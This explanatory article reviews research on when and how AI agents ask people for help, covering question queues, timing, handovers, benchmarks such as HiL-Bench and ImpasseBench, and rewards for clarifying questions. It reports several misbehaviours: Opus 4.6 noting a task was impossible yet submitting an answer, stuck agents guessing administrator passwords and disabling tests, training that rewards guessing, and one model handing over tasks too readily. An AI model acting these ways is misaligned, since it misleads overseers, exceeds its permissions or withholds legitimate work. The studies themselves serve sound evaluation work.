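It might seem that an agent with plenty to do can put off its question. Wang and colleagues proved that the opposite can be true. Take an agent with a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and suppose that one search always finds an answer that is there. The person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and the other costs are all 1. The expected total costs are:

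| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking first. The agent can't do this work while it searches, so it still has the work to do after a successful search. If it asks first and gets an immediate reply, it has done the work while the person was answering. The checkout agent therefore has a reason to send the discount question now, since it can work on the address and payment pages while it waits.

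The difference in this example is small, but the pattern is common. In at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined where agents could search repeatedly, one more period of other work raised the expected number of questions the person answered. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask may therefore reward the slower ones.

Asking first is better here only because the agent can keep searching afterwards and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If the agent has to stop searching once it asks, it does better to search first. Software that manages these requests should therefore let an agent remove a question from the queue, which also saves the developer from answering questions that no longer matter.

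### Which question the person should answer first

An obvious way to order a queue is to give every question a score based on its own urgency and difficulty, then answer the highest. Wang and colleagues proved that no such score is always right, using three tasks with a person who is always available:

- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself.
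- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer it.

| Questions waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A, the urgent question, first. When C joins, the person should start with B, although nothing about A or B has changed. While the person answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. If the person starts with A, both B and C will probably have to wait. A score calculated from each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both queues.

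Calculating the best order exactly takes too long for more than a few agents, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. The policy calculates the lowest expected cost for each task if it has the person to itself, and for each pair of tasks if they share the person. The pair's cost minus the two separate costs is the sharing penalty. For example, if two agents have no other work and can't find the answers themselves, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, then the less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, and the penalty is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost, including these penalties.

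On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was never more than 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of having each agent search once before asking.

Most of this advantage comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly, and little from coordination. On the same 864 sets, the pairwise policy's costs were on average only 1.1% lower than those of a policy in which each agent weighs only its own costs. In separate simulations, this saving rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A developer with four agents can probably do without the pairwise policy, while a company that sends dozens of agents' questions to one expert has more to gain from it.

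Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time. When searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the policy that ignored the other agents if the scripted person was available a quarter of the time, and the same if the person was always available. The 11.2% is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely, although the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

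The model assumes that every answer is correct and that a central program has accurate estimates of how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. Wrong estimates usually did little harm, but the simpler policy did better when the program greatly overestimated how busy the person was. A team without such a program can still apply the lesson of A, B and C by having each request state whether the agent is still searching and how likely the search is to succeed. The developer can then see that the agent may resolve an urgent question without help.

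### How early to ask

A question can also arrive too late to be useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by removing one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected steps. The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint or background context. In one test, where agents used software tools for short tasks, the proportion of tasks that they completed at least once in three attempts was:

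| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal does nearly everything wrong from the first step, so learning the goal at 30% was only about a quarter as valuable as learning it at 10%. The paper concludes that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The table supports this only weakly, because 36% is barely above the 33% for agents that never received the information, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of task and model.

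The paper's summary also states that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none, but its coding results contradict this. On code repairs, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% if they never learned it. Late information about constraints also raised success, from 56% to 68%. The checkout's discount rule is a constraint on code, so a late question about it is still worth sending. In a third test, on office tasks, timing made no clear difference when the goal was missing, but agents seldom succeeded at these tasks even with full instructions.

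The safest conclusion is that an agent should check what it is supposed to produce before it starts. Three models from late 2025 did not do this on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Handing over before the customer loses patience

Timing also matters when a person has to take over the work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. A randomly chosen group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, and took over when a monitoring program flagged a problem or when they expected one. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

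In the simple chats, the agent saved time but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To see when a human takeover helped, Wang, Zhu and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats the agent started with a similar one that a person handled throughout.

| Who took over, and why | Change in rating | Change in customers who came back with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, after the program detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | None detected | None detected |
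| Worker, after the program detected frustration | −0.93 | +6.0 percentage points |
| Worker, on their own initiative | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody | −0.86 | None detected |

Takeovers for technical problems, and those that workers began themselves, usually came early in the chat. Takeovers prompted by frustration came late, and workers put less effort into them. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other takeovers, and were less likely to explain and follow up on their own initiative. They expressed about as much empathy as usual. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers held back because they thought the customer was already lost.

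The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of lateness. The experiment assigned workers at random, but not the reasons for takeovers. The matching was based on how upset and urgent each customer's first message was, so it couldn't account for what went wrong later. Customers the program flagged as frustrated would tend to give low ratings even if a worker arrived early, while many of the customers they were matched with never became frustrated. These differences don't explain the drop in workers' effort as easily, though an angry customer may also leave workers less to do.

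An agent should hand a customer over to a worker as soon as it recognizes that the problem is beyond it. If it tries three more solutions to avoid bothering the worker, it may avoid a request, but the customer may no longer want help by the time the worker takes over. The request should list what the customer has already tried so that the worker doesn't ask the customer to repeat it.

The experiment also shows that people can use the attention they get back for harder work. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the harder chats, which they still handled themselves, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points.

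### When to bundle questions

Sending several questions together reduces interruptions. Suppose a developer needs five minutes to recover from each interruption and one minute to answer each question. Three questions sent separately take 18 minutes, while three in one message take eight.

Agents combine questions more often when a budget limits the number of messages. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 53% of optional messages contained more than one question when there was no limit, and 64% did when the agent could send only one. This is why a single message helped so much in the shopping tasks. But a limit on messages can also lead an agent to send one very long message, so a budget should limit the questions in each message as well.

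Bundling doesn't remove the danger that a reviewer will answer the easiest question and overlook the rest. Each question in the message needs its own number, options and default, so that the developer can answer two and leave the third. No experiment covered here compared a bundle like this with the same questions sent separately, so the following conditions rest on reasoning:

- The same person can answer all of them. A question for marketing would hold up the developer's reply.
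- No answer makes another question unnecessary. The agent should learn whether the discounts stack before it asks how the receipt should show both.
- None of them is holding up work while the agent collects the others.

The last condition is compatible with the finding that an agent with other work should ask early, as long as the software separates adding a question to the queue from notifying the person. The checkout agent can add its discount question as soon as it finds the gap, and the developer will see it when they next check the queue. The software sends a notification only when waiting longer would do more harm than an interruption, for example when the address and payment pages are finished and the agent has nothing left to do.

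People often check on their agents in sessions and answer several questions at once. Wang and colleagues don't include this in their model, but they point out that questions should then be ready when a session starts. Before the session, an agent could finish its searches, remove any questions it has answered, and put the rest in order.

Grouping requests for permission is riskier than grouping other questions. A list of ten actions with one "approve all" button is quick to use, but if nine are routine and the tenth deletes customer records, the reviewer may well miss the deletion. The software can group the nine, or let a rule approve them in advance, but the deletion should have its own message and button.

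## Training and testing models on the requests they make

Budgets, queues and second checks filter an agent's requests but don't change the model that writes them. Training can change the model, but it usually scores a model on whether the finished task passes its tests, which does little to teach a model to ask. Suppose a model practices on the checkout task with nobody to answer questions, and the tests accept only $80. It passes half the time if it guesses between $72 and $80 and never passes if it stops to ask, so training strengthens the guessing. A simulated developer who answers questions would solve only part of the problem, because an attempt that happens to guess $80 still scores as well as one that gets the answer by asking.

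*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) points out that most tests of coding agents supply complete specifications and score only the result, so they can't distinguish an agent that would guess from one that would ask. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) argues that scoring each reply separately makes the problem worse. A clarifying question doesn't complete any of the task by itself, so a confident first draft usually scores higher.

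### Planting blockers in solvable tasks

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues took 300 tasks that leading models could already solve, half of them software changes and half database queries. Domain experts added three to five blockers to each, 1,131 in total. About 42% of the blockers are missing information, such as a query for the number of "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that lists southern ones.

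Each blocker had to be realistic, essential to the task and independent of the others, with one exact answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. For example, the experts couldn't use a missing port number as a blocker if the answer was the common default, 8080. Human auditors reviewed each task five or six times, and automated runs tested it further. The reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers in advance.

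An agent can see most of the gaps only after it starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of these blockers, though checking the goal first is still sensible.

A fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the task's blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and it resolves at most one blocker per question, so an agent gains nothing by asking about several blockers in one message.

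### How ASK-F1 works

ASK-F1 combines two measures of an agent's questions. Precision is the share of its questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean:

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For a task with five blockers, it works out as follows:

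| Agent's behavior | Precision | Recall | ASK-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | None to calculate | 0% | 0% |
| Asks one question, which is relevant | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Asks 50 questions, four of them relevant | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks five questions, four of them relevant | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With an ordinary average, the agent that asked 50 questions would score 44%, which is far too high for an agent that sends a message every few minutes. ASK-F1 counts every blocker equally, which is reasonable in HiL-Bench because missing any one of them fails the task. In ordinary work, though, the stacking rule matters much more than the format of the receipt.

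### How well models ask

The first models that Trinh and colleagues tested did well when given full information and badly when they had to ask for it. The researchers counted a task as a success if the model completed it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries: full information | Queries: must ask | ASK-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | ASK-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
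| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The size of the drop is partly due to how the test works, since an agent can find most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers has only a 14% chance of asking about all four, if the chances are independent. Over three attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 36%, close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on queries.

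The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

These models are no longer the best. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. These figures appear to be success rates over three attempts. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both kinds of task in the original paper, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

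Models almost never complete these tasks without asking questions, so the leading agents must now be finding every blocker in most of them. But the success rate doesn't measure how many needless questions they ask. Newer models also don't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3%, compared with 39.7% for GPT-5.5.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on 3%. Adding a separate tool for asking and detailed instructions on when to use it raised these rates to 53% and 15%. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. A prompt for asking that works for one team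 may therefore do little for another, so teams should test copied prompts with their own coding tool.

### Rewarding relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks of one kind. The model gained 0.3 in reward for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found.

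On 30 tasks held back from training, precision, recall and the success rate all rose. Training on either database queries or software tasks also improved the model's questions on the other, although these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing what it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, but both kinds of task used the same style of planted blocker and the same simulated human. The test set was also small enough that a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

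The reward also allows many needless questions. In a task with four blockers, a relevant question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, for a total of 0.55. So the model gains, on average, from asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of being relevant, which is a lower threshold than most developers would want.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, include the final answer in the reward. They built a benchmark, AskBench, by removing details from ordinary questions with known answers or adding false claims to them. For training, they prepared a separate set of questions in the same way. With incomplete questions, the training works like this:

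1. A language model removes or blurs details that the answer depends on and lists what it removed. From a medical question, it might remove the patient's age and history of diabetes.
2. The model in training sees the incomplete question and can either ask or answer. A judge model, which has the original question, reveals only the details it asks for.
3. On each turn before the last, the model loses 2 points for answering too soon and 0.8 for a question that targets nothing on the list. It earns 0.8 for a question that targets some of the missing details and 1 for a question that targets all of them.
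4. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and another question loses 2.

Zhao and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. On AskBench's incomplete questions, the model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%, and it asked unnecessary further questions in 3% of cases.

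Better asking can't explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the model also improved from 65% to 94% after training on medical questions with no missing information. On another test, it answered every clear request directly before training but only 62.5% of them afterwards. That test may have included only eight clear requests, since all the scores reported for them are multiples of one-eighth.

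Zhao and colleagues trained a second version to correct false claims in users' questions. The share of answers it gave only after correcting every false claim rose from 18.8% to 89.4%, but it asked an unnecessary question in 46.3% of conversations. The reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's time, and it is highest for a single question that covers everything, which a busy reviewer might find the hardest to answer.

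### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

CollabLLM judges a reply by how the conversation continues after it, so it doesn't need a list of missing details. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Another asks which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. Both replies would score zero on immediate success, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code.

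Wu and colleagues instead have a second language model play the user for the next few turns after each reply. They score the resulting conversations for task success and engagement, with a penalty for length, and average the scores to get the reward for the original reply. With only two turns simulated, the clarifying question earned a much higher reward than the code because the question had already led to a correct function.

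In simulation, training Llama 3.1 8B this way improved task results by an average of 18.5% over the better of two untrained versions, one of which was prompted to ask questions. Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model with 201 people who used an assistant to write blog posts, stories or personal statements. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% faster. They finished 15.6% faster than with the prompted version. One participant complained that the prompted version asked the same questions "over and over", but another said that the trained model also asked for information they had already given.

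The model learned to ask more often, even when it didn't need to. On a test it hadn't trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Training a model to respond to the price of a question

How readily an agent should ask depends on who is answering and what they are doing. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model that adjusts to this. Its instructions include a price for each clarifying question, α, and a price for each word of the final answer, β. It can answer directly, give an answer for each of several interpretations, or ask a question first. Its score is

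score = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100.

The training uses self-play, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Only the simulated user has access to the intended interpretation of the question. One example question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team.

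Suppose that each meaning is equally likely, that asking a question loses 20 points, and that there is no penalty for length. A guess scores 100 or 0, for an average of 50, while asking always scores 80. A model trained on the highest-scoring conversation would learn from a lucky guess. Berant and colleagues therefore average each strategy's score over all the meanings, pick the best strategy, which here is asking, and train only on conversations that used it. They adapted this step from *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which used it to stop a model from learning from lucky guesses about when to search for information.

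After three rounds of training, a Gemma 2 9B model changed how often it asked in line with the price. Larger models that only had the prices in their instructions did this weakly or got it backwards. These are the shares of conversations with a clarifying question on a general-knowledge test:

| Price of a question | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
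| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model scored 54.3 on average, compared with 11.5 for the same model with instructions only and 45.5 for one that always asked. It also responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. It was less reliable on individual questions. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best strategy, the model made the right change in 62% of cases on the financial test and 45% on the general-knowledge test.

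Someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question. For the checkout agent, a program could raise the penalty while the developer is in a meeting and lower it during time set aside to answer agents' questions. It could also raise the penalty after each question, which would work like an interruption budget without a hard limit.

Each of these methods used a different model and different tests, so their scores don't show which is best. All of them reward a question for what it leads to. Deng and colleagues' information-gain reward also does this, by crediting each question that brings the model closer to the user's goal.

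### Agents that keep going when they are stuck

Sometimes the agent needs a person to change something, such as a file permission, and no answer in words will help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this with ImpasseBench, which puts barriers in the way of 102 software repairs that are otherwise solvable. There are 12 barriers in four groups:

- Six need outside help, such as a folder the agent may not write to.
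- Three prevent testing but still allow useful changes to the code.
- Two are temporary and disappear if the agent tries again.
- In one, the reported bug has already gone, and the agent should say so.

For each barrier, Chen and colleagues defined the evidence an agent needed to know what was wrong. For a protected folder, this was a refused edit plus either a check of who owns the folder or a failed attempt to change its permissions. This let them measure what agents did once they had that evidence. They collected 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each from eight models, and compared runs with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. Even without the tool, an agent could stop and report that its work was unverified.

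For the six barriers that need outside help, the results were:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gathered enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average further actions after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued until a limit stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that | 3.9% | 0.7% |

On average, agents had enough evidence to see what was wrong after seven or eight steps. Most of the wasted effort came after that point, as did all the unsafe requests, which included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests. Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop therefore makes it safer and cheaper to run. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

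The tool also made GPT-5.6 Terra too quick to give up. The model handed over nine tasks with temporary faults that would have cleared on another try. Qwen3-Coder 30B, by contrast, used the tool in only 19.7% of runs where it needed help. Chen and colleagues gave that model a monitor that recognized the pattern of evidence and reminded it to review what it could still do. In a separate test where a script removed the barrier after each handover, the monitor raised the share of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

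The language model GPT-5.6 Terra graded 3,149 of the requests that agents sent through the tool. Nearly all fully described the barrier and the help required, but 35.7% didn't make clear what the agent had already changed or tested. Someone who takes over the repair needs that information, though someone who only fixes the folder's permissions may not. A form for these requests should therefore have a separate field for progress. Terra gave its own requests the highest marks, although it didn't know which model had written them.

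### What simulated reviewers leave out

In HiL-Bench, the simulated human is always available, always knows the answer and never gets tired. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the chance of at least one wrong answer grows with each question. If a developer answers correctly 80% of the time, an agent that asks about all four blockers in a task will get four correct answers only 41% of the time.

The simulated human is also given the list of blockers, so extra context doesn't improve its answers, as with the scripted helper in the robot tests. The score therefore measures whether an agent asks about the right thing, but not whether it helps a person answer correctly. AskBench has the same limitation, and few tests of current agents measure whether real people answer correctly.

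Training with an unrealistic simulated user can also produce gains that disappear with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

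Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants side by side for writing tasks and picked the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-playing user didn't significantly improve the assistant on a separate benchmark.

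Role-played users can be useful in training. Wu and colleagues trained with one and improved the experience of 201 real people. But a gain in simulation is weak evidence until people have tried the resulting model. Designers could program a simulated reviewer to make more mistakes when a request lacks context, but their assumptions would then determine the size of the effect.

### A trial with real reviewers

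A trial could measure the effect directly by sending people the same question in different forms. Suppose 64 developers spend an hour learning about a fictional shop, including its specification, its launch plan and who decides what. The next day, each developer works on a separate coding task for three hours while an agent sends them 24 requests about the shop. Each request concerns a different planted blocker with a known right answer. For some requests, the right answer is that someone else should make the decision.

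Each request has eight versions, made by combining three features:

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The question alone | The relevant facts, where the agent looked, and what depends on the answer |
| Answer options | Free text | A list that includes "something else" and "someone else decides" |
| Recommendation | Hidden | Shown, with a reason |

A program randomly assigns the versions so that each developer sees three requests in each version and no blocker twice. The agent's recommendation is right for 15 blockers and wrong for nine, because agents tend to ask when they are unsure. Developers earn a bonus for correct answers and for progress on their own task, which discourages them from rushing the requests or lingering over them.

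The main outcome is whether the developer's answer is correct. The trial should also record:

- whether the agent's finished code is right, since a correct answer can still be too vague to act on;
- how long the developer takes to answer and then to resume their own work;
- how much of their own work they finish;
- how often they accept a wrong recommendation;
- whether they answer the last eight requests less accurately than the first eight.

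A comparison needs about 290 answers on each side to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. The trial would produce 1,536 answers, 768 with each feature and 768 without it. The nine blockers with wrong recommendations would get 288 answers on each side, just about enough to measure the harm a bad recommendation does.

The results would let a team decide whether a longer request is worth reading. For example, extra context might take a minute to read and raise accuracy by ten percentage points. If a wrong answer took four hours to fix, the context would save an average of 24 minutes of fixing per request, so it would be worth including. If a wrong answer took five minutes to fix, the context would save only 30 seconds, and the shorter request would be better.

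Researchers could then send the same 192 messages to simulated reviewers. If the simulated reviewers answered best on the same messages as the developers did, they could replace developers in future tests of wording at a fraction of the price. If not, the developers' answers, including the wrong ones, would be the right data for training better simulated reviewers.
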